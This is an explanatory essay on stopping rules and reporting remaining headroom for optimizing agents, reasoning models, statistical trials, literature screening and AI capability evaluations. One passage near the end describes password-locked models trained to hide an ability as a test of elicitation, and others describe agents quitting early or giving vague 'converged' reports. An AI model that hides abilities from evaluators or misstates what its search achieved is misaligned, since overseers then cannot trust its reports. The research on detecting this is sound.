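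The classification of stops is uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 judged almost all the sessions, and Claude Fable 5.2 judged Opus 5.5's own. The researchers then had GPT-6.1 Sol judge the 180 sessions of the six Claude models again, and its classification of the stop matched the original judgment in 75% of them. In 37 of the 45 disagreements, one judge classified the agent as having stopped without a reason and the other as having gone on without gain, so the exact split between those two failures is doubtful. At most five of the disagreements could have involved a justified stop, so such stops would be rare by either judge's count. Nobody read the disputed sessions to find out which judge was right.

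### When extra steps don't help

Telling an agent to continue is useful only if it can use the extra time productively. *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang et al., 2025) tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GLM-4.5, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B. The agents had to discover hidden rules by experiment, such as how letters on a grid affect a player's score and energy, and could submit their conclusions only once.

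Some models submitted very early, so the researchers ran one version with a fixed number of experiments and another in which agents could choose when to stop. The difference was largest on a task about the rules that transform sequences of letters, where agents that were free to stop made 18 to 25 tool calls on average, compared with 54 to 99 in the fixed version. Qwen3-235B's score fell by 6.4 points as a result. But Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about 4 points on each of the other two tasks when it could choose when to stop, so a fixed number of steps isn't always better than letting the agent decide.

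Larger budgets didn't reliably help GLM-4.5. On the grid task, its score rose to 7.3 out of 100 with 125 experiments and fell to 6.6 with 150. On a task about the genetics of an invented organism, it did best with 25 experiments, the smallest number tested. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the long record of experiments, which can overload the model with information and confuse it. The agent did better when the system cleared the conversation near its maximum length and had the agent reread its own notes. These models are old, and current ones can probably handle much longer records.

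Agents may also fail to notice that a task is hopeless. Zheng and colleagues cite *BAGEN* (2026), a study of language-model agents' awareness of their budgets, as evidence that agents keep using resources on tasks they are bound to fail. They also cite *AgentTime* (2026) for the finding that agents misjudge how long they take. An agent with both weaknesses can't reliably weigh the time and resources another attempt would take against its likely gain.

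### How training changes persistence

An agent's persistence depends partly on the examples it learned from. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate about 59,000 recordings of a stronger model completing command-line tasks. They made four versions, which differed only in how much of each recording the model learned from, and gave each version eight attempts at every task in Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks.

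| Training used the first | Successful attempts, all tasks | Repairing a Fortran build | Exercise with the Vim text editor | Steps per run in Vim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 78 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 28.3 |
| 8,000 tokens | 97 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 13.0 |
| 12,000 tokens | 111 | 3 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 18.8 |
| 16,000 tokens | 110 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 23.1 |

Short excerpts rarely showed the stronger model recovering from a mistake, and models trained on them often gave up after making one. In a task to collect data from a website, the 4,000-token version detected a problem with its program but treated it as acceptable. The 16,000-token version was much better at recovering, and it repaired the Fortran build, which always fails at first, in seven of eight attempts.

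Dang and colleagues say the longest training shifted the agent from under-persistence to over-persistence. In some failed attempts at the website task, the 16,000-token version wrote a working program, found a minor formatting problem and broke the program while trying to fix it. Across all tasks, its successful runs took 12.7 steps on average, compared with 10.8 for the 12,000-token version, and it had no more successes overall. Continuing is riskier in these tasks than on AutoLab, because the agent can ruin a finished solution, while AutoLab keeps the best version.

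The evidence for better recovery is stronger than the evidence for too much persistence. With eight attempts per task, a difference of one or two successes could easily be due to chance. The Vim exercise also doesn't fit a simple trend, since the version with the least training used the most steps. The researchers offer a mathematical explanation of why longer training stops improving the model's imitation, but they say it doesn't explain the change in persistence.

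Training on selected examples worked better than training on all of them. The researchers trained the 8,000-token version further on the three quarters of long recordings whose later parts it already predicted best. This raised successes at 16,000 tokens from 110 to 126. However, the new version succeeded in only one of eight attempts at the Vim exercise, so the selection didn't correct every case of apparent overpersistence.

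A model can also learn the stopping decision directly. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *CaRT*, did this for medical diagnosis, where an agent reads a conversation with a patient and decides whether to ask for more information, and for mathematical reasoning. They built the medical training examples in pairs:

1. They found a point in a conversation where one question and its answer raised the success rate of a separate diagnostic model by at least 50%. They labelled this point "terminate".
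2. They replaced that last question and answer with a less useful one, so that the success rate dropped below 30%. They labelled this version "continue".
3. They had another language model, GPT-4o, write an explanation for each label, and trained the agent on the explanations along with the decisions.

The two conversations in a pair are nearly identical, so the agent can't learn to base its decision to stop on the conversation's length or how confident the last answer sounds. It has to learn to recognize whether the conversation contains the necessary information. Liu and colleagues report that their method improved the success rate and efficiency of information gathering over other fine-tuning methods, in medicine and in mathematics.

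A similar method might teach an optimizing agent not to stop merely because it has just submitted something, but the labels would be harder to get. In a diagnosis or a mathematics problem, researchers know the right answer and can measure how often the agent would reach it from any given point. In open-ended optimization, they would have to let many runs continue past the point where the agent would have stopped, and measure how much each one improved afterward.

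## Testing whether stopping decisions are calibrated

An agent that reports "no further improvement is possible" is hard to prove wrong, because usually nobody knows the best attainable value. It is easier to check a forecast of what would happen if the search went on:

> The chance of an improvement larger than $\varepsilon$ within a further budget $B$ is $q$.

When the record-matching agent stops, it might forecast a 10% chance that another 50 trials would save more than 0.3 seconds. Without the 0.3-second threshold $\varepsilon$, saving a millisecond would count as an improvement, and without the 50-trial limit $B$, there would be no set point at which to score the forecast. The forecast covers only what this procedure will find, so the agent can be well calibrated even though a version 3.4 seconds faster exists.

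### A hundred forecasts

Suppose an agent makes such a forecast at each of 100 stops, always with the same $\varepsilon$ and $B$, and someone then continues every search for the full budget.

| Stated chance of an improvement | Stops | Improvements expected | Improvements observed | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 2 | 6 | 15% |
| 10% | 30 | 3 | 6 | 20% |
| 20% | 20 | 4 | 5 | 25% |
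| 50% | 10 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| All | 100 | 14 | 22 | 22% |

When the agent estimated a 5% chance of finding an improvement, improvements were three times as common as predicted. If 5% were right, six or more improvements in 40 searches would occur only about 1.4% of the time, so the agent is probably overconfident. In the third row, the difference between five improvements and the predicted four could easily be luck.

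The Brier score summarizes such a table in one number, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where an improvement counts as 1 and no improvement as 0. A 5% forecast scores 0.9025 if an improvement follows and 0.0025 if none does, so lower is better. This agent scores 0.169. An agent that said 22% at every stop would be perfectly calibrated and would score 0.172, but its forecasts couldn't help anyone choose which searches to continue, because they wouldn't distinguish promising searches from exhausted ones.

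The Brier score penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the chance of improvement equally, but the mistakes they lead to rarely cost the same. Suppose the extra budget costs $10 and an improvement is worth $60 on average. Continuing without success loses $10, while stopping before an improvement forgoes $50. Continuing is worthwhile when the chance of an improvement is above 10/60, or about 17%.

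At these prices, continuing all the searches in the first row would have lost $40 in total. Continuing those in the other rows would have gained $60, $100 and $200. An agent that trusted its own forecasts would continue only the searches in the last two rows, so its overconfidence would cost it the $60 from the second row. If an improvement were worth $150, the threshold for continuing would drop to about 7%, and stopping the searches in the first row would cost $500. A single missed improvement doesn't show that a stop was wrong, because even when 5% forecasts are correct, one in twenty of those stops misses an improvement.

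### What stopping hides

The last two columns of the table are usually blank because the log ends when the agent stops. Someone who judges an agent only by its logs may therefore conclude that it should stop sooner.

One way to test stopping decisions is to continue a random sample of the stopped runs. The user has to draw the sample after the agent has made its forecast, so that neither of them can favour promising runs. If 22 of 100 continued runs improve, the rate for all stopped runs is probably between 14% and 31%. Detecting rare improvements takes larger samples, because the true rate could be as high as 3% even if none of the 100 improves. To save money, the user can continue doubtful cases more often than clear ones and weight the results accordingly, so that a run with a one-in-ten chance of being continued counts ten times.

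Random continuation shows only what happens within the extra budget. If training had stopped early in the plateau of the network that grokked the odd-even task, another 1,000 epochs would have made the stop look correct. Telling an agent to continue may also change how it works.

Another remedy is the matched comparison that Zheng and colleagues used for AI agents. It needs no new runs, but the agents that continued may have had better ideas left than those that stopped.

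The third remedy is to replay complete records, much as Zheng and colleagues replayed agents' runs under other rules. This makes huge tests practical. Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 million stopping decisions this way in *Don't Stop Me Now, 'Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*. A replay gives an exact answer for the recorded search, but it can't show what a different search would have found. It also covers only the kinds of task for which complete records exist.

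### Why the incumbent looks better than it is

Noisy measurements can distort the result even when a search continues. Suppose 20 versions of the record-matching program all take 12.6 seconds, and the agent measures each once, with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.1 seconds, and keeps the fastest. The lowest of 20 such measurements is on average 1.87 standard deviations too low, so the agent logs a best time of about 12.4 seconds.

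Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse*. Even if every estimate is right on average, the estimate of the option that looks best is on average too favourable, because the agent tends to pick options whose values it has overestimated. The effect is smaller when the options' true values lie further apart, and this pattern still held after Smith and Winkler corrected some of their numbers in 2007.

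In the example, the agent underestimates its headroom by 0.2 seconds if it compares the incumbent with a proven bound. If it uses the best score from other runs instead, the estimate could be wrong in either direction, because that score has probably benefited from luck too.

A false plateau can also occur when the incumbent's measured time is low by chance. A version that truly takes 12.5 seconds is a real improvement, but it has only a 16% chance of measuring below the incumbent's 12.4 seconds, so the agent will usually reject it and record another failure.

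The simplest correction is to measure the incumbent again and ignore the result that led to its selection. The average of 25 fresh measurements has a standard error of only 0.02 seconds. Checking a forecast also requires remeasuring the new incumbent in this way, or lucky measurements will count as improvements.

If the agent can take only a few measurements, it can use the Bayesian correction that Smith and Winkler propose, which moves each estimate towards what the agent expected beforehand. Suppose the versions' true times vary around 12.6 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the measurement noise has the same standard deviation. The best estimate for a version that measured 12.4 seconds is then 12.5, halfway between the measurement and the average. If the agent misjudges how much the true times vary, the correction will be too large or too small.

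### Why repeated checking spoils a guarantee

An agent that checks after every batch of trials whether it may stop, and stops at the first "yes", can also stop by chance, because each check is another opportunity for an unrepresentative run of failures to end the search.

Medical statisticians studied this problem because doctors want to end a trial as soon as one treatment is clearly better. In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how repeated tests on accumulating data raise the chance of a false result. Pocock's *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978) gives the rates of false results for two equally good treatments.

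| Number of looks at the data | Chance of a false result with a 5% test at each look | Level per look that keeps the total at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

With 1,000 looks the chance is 53%, and with unlimited looks a false result is certain. Five independent tests would err 23% of the time. The figure for five looks is lower because each look reuses the data from earlier ones. (*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, gives about 19% for five looks, which is the figure for ten in Pocock's table.)

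The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% error allowance among the looks, for example 1% for each of five. This keeps the total error within 5% however the looks are related, but it is stricter than necessary. The limits in the last column of the table are adjusted for the overlap between looks, which raises the limit for each of five looks to 1.58%. In a lymphoma trial that Pocock uses as an example, the difference between two drug combinations passed the 5% test at the fifth look but not the 1.58% test, so he calls it interesting but inconclusive.

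The shares needn't be equal. *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, the plan for a trial with three looks, sets levels of 0.15%, 1.81% and 4.37%. Stopping at the first look requires very strong evidence, but the final test is almost as easy to pass as if there had been no earlier ones. These methods require planning the looks in advance. An agent that doesn't know how often it will check can use shares that shrink fast enough that their total never exceeds 5%, however many checks it makes.

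A confidence sequence lets the agent check after every trial. It gives a range of plausible values each time, and with 95% probability every one of these ranges contains the true value. The agent can therefore stop whenever it likes, for any reason. The idea behind one kind of confidence sequence is an imaginary bet. Suppose the agent wants to test the hypothesis that every trial has at least a 5% chance of an improvement larger than $\varepsilon$:

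1. The agent starts with $1.
2. After a trial without such an improvement, it multiplies its money by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042. After an improvement, it multiplies its money by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2.
3. If the chance of an improvement is exactly 5%, the money stays the same on average, because $0.95\times\frac{0.99}{0.95}+0.05\times0.2=1$. If the chance is higher, the money shrinks on average.
4. Money that doesn't grow on average has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long the bet goes on. If it does reach $20, the agent rejects the hypothesis.

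The money reaches $20 after 73 failures in a row. A test that checks the results only once, at a planned point, would need 59, so checking after every trial takes 14 more trials. If one improvement occurs along the way, the agent needs 112 failures. To build a confidence sequence, the agent makes a similar bet against every possible value of the chance of improvement and keeps the values it hasn't rejected.

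The bet also works for searches that learn from earlier trials, because the hypothesis covers each trial given everything before it. But rejecting the hypothesis shows only that the chance fell below 5% at some point. The agent still has to assume that the chance won't rise again, as it could if the search found a new design idea.

### Stopping rules for document screening

Reviewers of the evidence on a medical question may have to screen thousands of abstracts to find the relevant studies. Software can learn from their decisions and show them the most promising abstracts next, but they must decide when to stop reading. They usually aim for a certain level of recall, the share of all relevant studies that they have found. Many past reviewers read every abstract, so researchers can test stopping rules on complete records.

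Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, propose that reviewers switch to drawing unread documents at random near the end of screening. Reviewers then stop when finding so few relevant documents would be unlikely if recall were still below the target.

The amount of sampling needed depends heavily on how many relevant documents there are. In one collection, reviewers had found 45 of 47 relevant documents when 5,029 remained unread. To be 95% confident of 95% recall, they had to rule out three or more relevant documents among the 5,029. This would take about 3,200 random draws, even if none turned up a relevant document. In another collection, they had to rule out 13 or more among 3,369, which would take only about 700 draws if none turned up a relevant document.

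Callaghan and Müller-Hansen tested their rule 100 times on each of 21 collections. It should miss the target at most 5% of the time, and it missed 3.29% of the time. A second version, which treats documents ranked by the software as if they were random draws, missed 0.95% of the time. The common rule of stopping after 50 irrelevant documents in a row missed 39% of the time. The 50-document rule saved 41% of the reading on average, while the two statistical versions saved 15% and 17%.

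The paper acknowledges that it doesn't formally account for repeated testing, although its rules check after every document. The error rates are low partly because the method is conservative. For example, random sampling sometimes started only after the reviewers had reached the target.

*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) solves the problem of repeated checks for legal document searches. Lawyers commonly label a random sample in advance and stop searching as soon as they have found the target share of the relevant documents in the sample. This stops too early on average. In a simple example with a target of 50% and ten relevant documents in the sample, the search finds on average only about 45% of all relevant documents.

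Lewis and colleagues instead fix in advance how many of the sample's relevant documents the reviewers must find. If the sample contains 14 relevant documents, the reviewers must find all 14 to claim 80% recall with 95% confidence. The rule fails only if all 14 are among the first 80% of relevant documents that the search finds, which has a probability of $0.8^{14}$, or 4.4%. Checking more often doesn't change that probability.

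With a small sample, the rule can require a lot of reading because the last of the 14 documents may turn up very late. With 158 relevant documents in the sample, the reviewers can stop after finding 135. In one test category, the most work required in any of 100 repetitions was 14 times as great with a sample of 14 as with a sample of 30. The larger sample took more work to label but saved far more reading.

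In the largest recent comparison, Repke and colleagues replayed 223 screening runs on 81 collections under 15 stopping rules. The table shows six of the rules with a 95% recall target, averaged over different settings. "Unnecessary reading" is the share of documents still unread when a run reached the target that reviewers then had to read. It is negative if a rule typically stopped before the target.

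| Basis of the rule | Runs that missed the target | Average recall | Unnecessary reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's test | 0% | 100% | 34% |
| Relevance scores with a confidence interval | 0% | 100% | 48% |
| Lewis and colleagues' sample | 0% | 100% | 52% |
| A curve fitted to past discoveries | 23% | 84% | 37% |
| The share of relevant documents in an initial sample | 51% | 89% | 14% |
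| Relevance scores on parts of the training data | 100% | 26% | −23% |

Only Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's rule never missed a target in any setting. (Müller-Hansen also co-wrote the comparison, which discloses this.) But it averaged 98% recall even when the target was 80%. A rule that never misses when its user would accept some misses is safe but poorly calibrated, and the user spends extra time reading as a result.

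Rules that stop after a run of irrelevant documents found only about a third of the relevant ones on average. Repke and colleagues observed that discoveries often pause and then resume, perhaps because the software's ranking gets stuck until it comes across a new cluster of relevant documents. Most rules stopped too early, during one of these pauses.

*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) tests a rule based on an estimate of how many relevant documents remain. With a 95% target, average recall was 95.92%, but many individual reviews could still have fallen short. Lewis, Gray and Noel (2023) apply confidence sequences to screening in *Confidence Sequences for Evaluating One-Phase Technology-Assisted Review*. Of 96 reviews that let software exclude documents, 57 didn't report their stopping rule, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Automation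 in Evidence Synthesis*.

### Error limits for reasoning models and agents

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and they often continue after reaching the right answer. Stopping them early saves computation but sometimes makes them miss the right answer. Researchers can let a model finish a set of questions with known answers, then choose the stopping threshold that uses the least computation while keeping errors below a limit. They need to leave a margin below that limit because the error rate in a limited sample may be lower than the rate on new questions.

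In *Conformal Thinking*, Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) set separate limits on how often a model stops because it is confident in a wrong answer and how often it gives up on a question it would have solved. To limit the second error, they let the model continue only while its confidence rises on schedule. They chose thresholds on 50 questions and tested them on others, repeating this over 40 random splits. The error rate often exceeded the limit without a margin, especially for giving up too soon, but consistently stayed below it with one. The limit on giving up was harder to keep when the test questions needed longer reasoning than those used to set the threshold.

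*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) limits the share of questions that a model gets wrong only because it stopped early. A single stopping rule tested on 99 questions can be certified to meet a 5% limit with 95% confidence only if stopping early causes at most one wrong answer. On mathematics questions with two Qwen3 models, a learned stopping rule saved 25% to 51% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 2.9 percentage points. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, cutting every answer off at the same length saved more tokens than the learned rule.

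The guarantee applies only to questions like those used for calibration. When Dong and colleagues calibrated a rule on one task and used it on another, it exceeded the 5% limit in 18 of 44 pairs of tasks. Recalibrating on the new task brought every pair under the limit. They therefore recommend a periodic audit that lets the model finish a sample of questions, a form of random continuation.

When an agent's attempt at a task is checked several times, the error rates of the checks can add up. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) abort an attempt if it seems bound to fail. At each of the first six rounds, a simple statistical model predicts failure from the agent's internal activations. If two checks each let 98% of successful attempts through, together they may let through between 96% and 98%, depending on whether they stop the same attempts. Ruan and colleagues therefore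 set one target for all the checks together.

The experiments used three small models and two simulated environments, a crafting game and an online shop, with four targets between 90% and 97% for the share of successful attempts not stopped early. In all 24 combinations, the average share was within 2.4 percentage points of the target. At the 90% target, the method saved between 25% and 60% of the tokens.

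Individual results varied more than these averages suggest. The researchers chose the best of 46,656 threshold combinations on a limited sample, so that combination tended to look better than it was, as the optimizer's curse predicts. In a separate test on the crafting game, up to 12 of 20 random splits missed the target when the researchers chose thresholds without a safety margin, compared with at most four when they used a margin of two percentage points.

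The recommended way to get a firm guarantee is to fix the stopping rule and then test it once on new data. Even if the rule aborts no attempt that would have succeeded, the test needs 149 such attempts to show with 95% confidence that the rule lets at least 98% of would-be successes continue, and 299 to show the same for 99%.

The same calculation gives the cost of certifying an optimizing agent's stopping rule. Suppose the user wants to be 95% confident that the rule cuts off at most 5% of the searches that would have improved by more than $\varepsilon$ within the budget $B$. The user needs at least 59 such searches, and the rule must not cut off any of them. If 22% of searches improve, as in the table of 100 stops, the user has to continue about 270 searches, which costs $2,700. If the rule cuts off one of the improving searches, the user needs 93 of them, or about 420 searches in total.

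## How to report the remaining headroom

The company that receives the 12.4-second program will probably not read the agent's log. If the agent's closing message is "no further improvement is possible", the company can't tell whether the agent proved a limit, ran out of trials or gave up. A good report gives the company enough information to decide whether to pay for more search.

### Rewriting "the search has converged"

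Suppose an agent uses a simulator to reduce the cost of a chemical process by adjusting six settings. It runs 20 local searches from random starting points, and they end at five local optima, with costs of $118, $121, $122, $127 and $134 per tonne. The agent reports that the search has converged. This is true of each local search, but a reader may think it means that $118 is the lowest possible cost.

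Suppose also that the company has an order for 1,000 tonnes and that each search costs $50. The agent could then report the following:

| Part of the report | In this case |
|---|---|
| Incumbent and how the agent measured it | $118 per tonne in the simulator, which always gives the same cost for the same settings. Nobody has tried these settings in the plant. |
| Best bound and its assumptions | At least $96 per tonne, the cost of the raw materials at today's prices with no waste. The headroom is at most $22. |
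| What the agent searched | Six settings, from 20 random starts. From cheapest to most expensive, the searches reached the five optima 4, 7, 1, 5 and 3 times. |
| What it did not search | Other catalysts and changes to the equipment. |
| Chance and size of an improvement | Another 20 searches have a 13% chance of beating $118, perhaps by about $3. |
| Reason for stopping | Those searches would cost $1,000 and save about $400 on average. |
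| What would reopen the search | An order above about 1,300 tonnes, cheaper simulation, a new catalyst, or a plant test that contradicts the simulator. |

The 13% comes from Boender and Rinnooy Kan's model, with the added assumption that every optimum is equally likely to be the best. The chance of an improvement is then $5\times(1/19-1/39)$. The chance of finding any new optimum in those 20 searches is 56%, but most new optima would be worse than the incumbent. The agent has little evidence about the size of an improvement, so it uses the $3 gap between its two best optima as a rough guide.

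The report also lets readers check the agent's reasoning. A reader who distrusts the model's prior can see that the searches reached one of the optima only once, and use the Good-Turing estimate instead. Someone with an order for 5,000 tonnes can see that the agent's reason for stopping doesn't apply to them.

### What solver messages leave out

Solvers attach a short message to every result. *Optimization Status Codes* lists the messages of Gurobi, a commercial solver, and IBM's *CPXMIP_OPTIMAL_TOL* describes one message from CPLEX, another commercial solver.

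| Message | What it means | What the user still needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| OPTIMAL (Gurobi) | The solver reached optimality within the tolerances | The tolerances and the final gap |
| OPTIMAL_TOL (CPLEX) | The gap is within the tolerance, but the solver has not proved the solution optimal | The final gap |
| LOCALLY_OPTIMAL (Gurobi) | The solution meets the first-order optimality conditions | Whether a better solution exists, nearby or far away |
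| SUBOPTIMAL (Gurobi) | The solver has a solution but could not meet the tolerances | The final gap |
| TIME_LIMIT (Gurobi) | Time ran out | Whether there is a solution, and its gap |

When Gurobi reports a solution as optimal, the remaining gap can still be worth a lot of money. According to Gurobi's *MIPGap*, the solver stops with an optimal result once the gap is below the user's tolerance, which by default is 0.01% of the incumbent's value. On a plan that costs $50 million, that is $5,000, but with a 5% tolerance the gap can be almost $2.5 million. Gurobi explains that the gap often shrinks in jumps, so the final gap may be much smaller than the tolerance. A report should therefore give the final gap.

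A solver that returns LOCALLY_OPTIMAL may have stopped at a saddle point rather than a local optimum, because a saddle point can also meet the first-order conditions. A time-limit status doesn't indicate how good the solution is. JuMP's *Solutions* lists the same code for runs that timed out with and without a solution, so the user has to check separately how many results the solver returned.

More information can be lost when one program passes a result to another. PuLP, a Python library for calling solvers, has converted CPLEX's code for "time limit reached, solution available" into "optimal". Yet Another Math Programming Consultant's *Solve status* (2021) describes a similar problem in CVXR, an R library. When time ran out before the solver had found a whole-number solution, CVXR returned "unbounded", meaning that the objective can improve without limit. When the solver had found one by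 then, CVXR returned both "optimal" and "optimal_inaccurate". The modelling system GAMS uses separate codes for the status of the solution and the reason the solver stopped.

Reporting the incumbent's value and the bound along with the message also helps users catch errors. SAS's *Problem Note 70740* warns that one solver could return the wrong solution when it reached its time limit. Users could recognize the error because the returned solution's value was not between the best value and the bound in the log.

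### Intervals and probabilities

The agent could also report that the lowest possible cost of the chemical process is between $96 and $118. If the bound's assumptions are right, this interval is certain to contain the minimum, but it doesn't show where the minimum is likely to be, so the midpoint of $107 shouldn't be read as an estimate of it. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the best few results would look the same, but it could miss the minimum even if all its assumptions were right. The report therefore has to state which kind of interval it gives.

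How people draw an interval matters too. METR estimates AI models' time horizons, meaning how long human experts take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* complains that a graph of these estimates cut off the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6. The upper end was the less certain one, and the one that mattered for judging how capable the model might be.

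Intervals usually leave out errors in the statistical model behind them. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent AI models' time horizons by up to 20%. The effect on earlier AI models was smaller, because results become more sensitive to modelling choices as the AI models approach the limit of what the tasks can measure.

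A probability of improvement is easier to act on than an interval, but only for the budget it refers to. In the chemical example, the chance of beating the incumbent is 1.3% for the next search, 24% for 200 searches, and only 26% for unlimited searching, so multiplying the single-search figure by the number of searches would badly overestimate the chance for a larger budget. The probability also doesn't indicate the size of the gain or what a different method could find.

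### Why an AI system's test score is a lower limit

Reporting headroom matters a great deal when evaluators test whether an AI system has a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Evaluators try different prompts, tools and extra training to get the system's best performance, a process called elicitation. Here the incumbent is the best score so far, and the headroom is how much higher the system could score with better elicitation.

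A model that fails a task might succeed with methods the evaluators didn't try, so its score is a lower limit on its ability, provided that it didn't memorize the answers or guess luckily. Picking the best of many methods on the same test can also inflate the score through the optimizer's curse. To reduce this risk, METR's guidelines (2024) have evaluators improve their methods on one set of tasks and measure the result on another.

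Further effort can improve performance a lot. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times more computing power. According to *The Elicitation Game*, people have discovered hidden abilities in many models, sometimes long after release.

*The Elicitation Game* also describes a way to measure how often elicitation fails to reveal an ability that a model has. Researchers train a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, then test whether other methods can reveal the ability without the password. Because they know the ability is there, they can estimate each method's probability of detecting it. That estimate may not apply to abilities that nobody hid on purpose.

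### What evaluators report

METR's guidelines treat failures differently depending on how easy they are to fix. A spurious failure has an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks. For example, an agent may submit its answer without checking it, or give up with most of its budget left. Evaluators should fix such failures or count the attempt as a success, so that giving up early isn't mistaken for a limit on the agent's ability. If there is no obvious fix, for example because the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept, evaluators should try to improve performance on the practice tasks but still count failures on the final test.

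The guidelines also allow evaluators to stop improving their methods once they have dealt with all spurious failures on the practice tasks and either addressed every major type of failure, or addressed the five most important causes and found that new types keep appearing. In the second case, they stop while they still know of problems they might be able to fix, so the final score probably leaves some headroom.

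At the end, the evaluators should describe why the agent failed on each task and declare that they know of no easy way to improve its performance dramatically and that their safety margin is sufficient. Ideally, another team then tries to do much better. This makes the declaration testable if everyone agrees beforehand how large an improvement counts and how much effort the second team may spend. METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way.

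In its protocol, UK AISI asks researchers to share negative results as well as positive ones, so that colleagues know which methods have already failed. It also considers who might use the model. Malicious users differ in skill and computing power, so the relevant headroom may be much smaller for a lone amateur than for a well-funded group.

In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, OpenAI states that its evaluations "represent a lower bound on potential capabilities". It says that more prompting, further training, longer runs and different supporting software could reveal more. The card gives numbers for one source of headroom. Astra refuses some biology questions, so OpenAI also calculates what the score would be if every refusal were a correct answer.

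| Test | OpenAI's threshold for concern | Score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge for making biological threats | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |

The adjustment changes the conclusion for the last test by raising Astra's score from well below the threshold to above it. OpenAI calls the adjusted score a conservative upper bound, but it only limits what Astra would have scored in this test without refusing. Better prompts or tools might also correct some of the wrong answers, so 90% isn't a limit on what the model could score.

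A developer that wants to act before a model becomes dangerous needs a margin. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends setting thresholds low enough to allow for incomplete elicitation and better methods in the future. If a score of 80% would be dangerous and better elicitation might add 15 points, the developer should act at 65%.

Evaluators also need to state which system they measured. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, prompts that triggered Claude Fable 5's safeguards never reached the model. In Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Evaluators who used Anthropic's API got a refusal, and could either count it as a failure or send the prompt to the older model. Two evaluators could therefore publish different scores for the same model on the same test.

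Some of these choices are safer to make before seeing any results, because evaluators could otherwise stop trying as soon as they get a score they like. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for preregistering AI evaluations and reporting them afterwards.

### Reporting how long an agent worked

Benchmark scores for AI agents have a similar problem because they depend partly on when the agent chose to stop. Zheng and colleagues recommend publishing the share of the time limit that the agent used and its gain per hour of work alongside the score. They also want benchmarks to state whether the system running the agent accepts the agent's decision to stop, and to record every intermediate score and the reason each run ended.

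These details can change which model looks better. When Zheng and colleagues simulated starting a new run whenever an agent quit, 4 of the 21 pairwise comparisons between models on AutoLab reversed. All four involved Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5, the two models that stopped earliest. Someone who can restart agents automatically might therefore choose a different model from someone who can't.

Gain per hour would be misleading by itself, because an agent can raise it by quitting early. But the score at the deadline ignores how much time the agent took to reach it.

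### Will anyone read it?

One objection is that few people read long reports. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi reviews a 319-page system card and warns that he will gloss over material that has changed little since earlier cards. If a regular reviewer of these documents skips parts of them, a busy manager will probably read even less.

For most decisions, one probability with a stated budget is enough. The agent could write, "The best cost is $118 per tonne. Spending another $1,000 on searches has a 13% chance of lowering it, perhaps by $3." The manager can multiply these numbers by the size of the order and decide whether to continue. Someone can also check such forecasts later, which is impossible with vague warnings.

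The forecast alone is not enough when the reader is considering something other than more of the same search. A developer deciding whether to release an AI model can't rely on a forecast for another week of testing, because users may spend years finding better ways to use it. An engineer who gets a new catalyst next year needs to know that the agent never tried other catalysts. The agent should therefore put the forecast first and attach the details of its search. This takes little extra work, since most of the details are already in its log.
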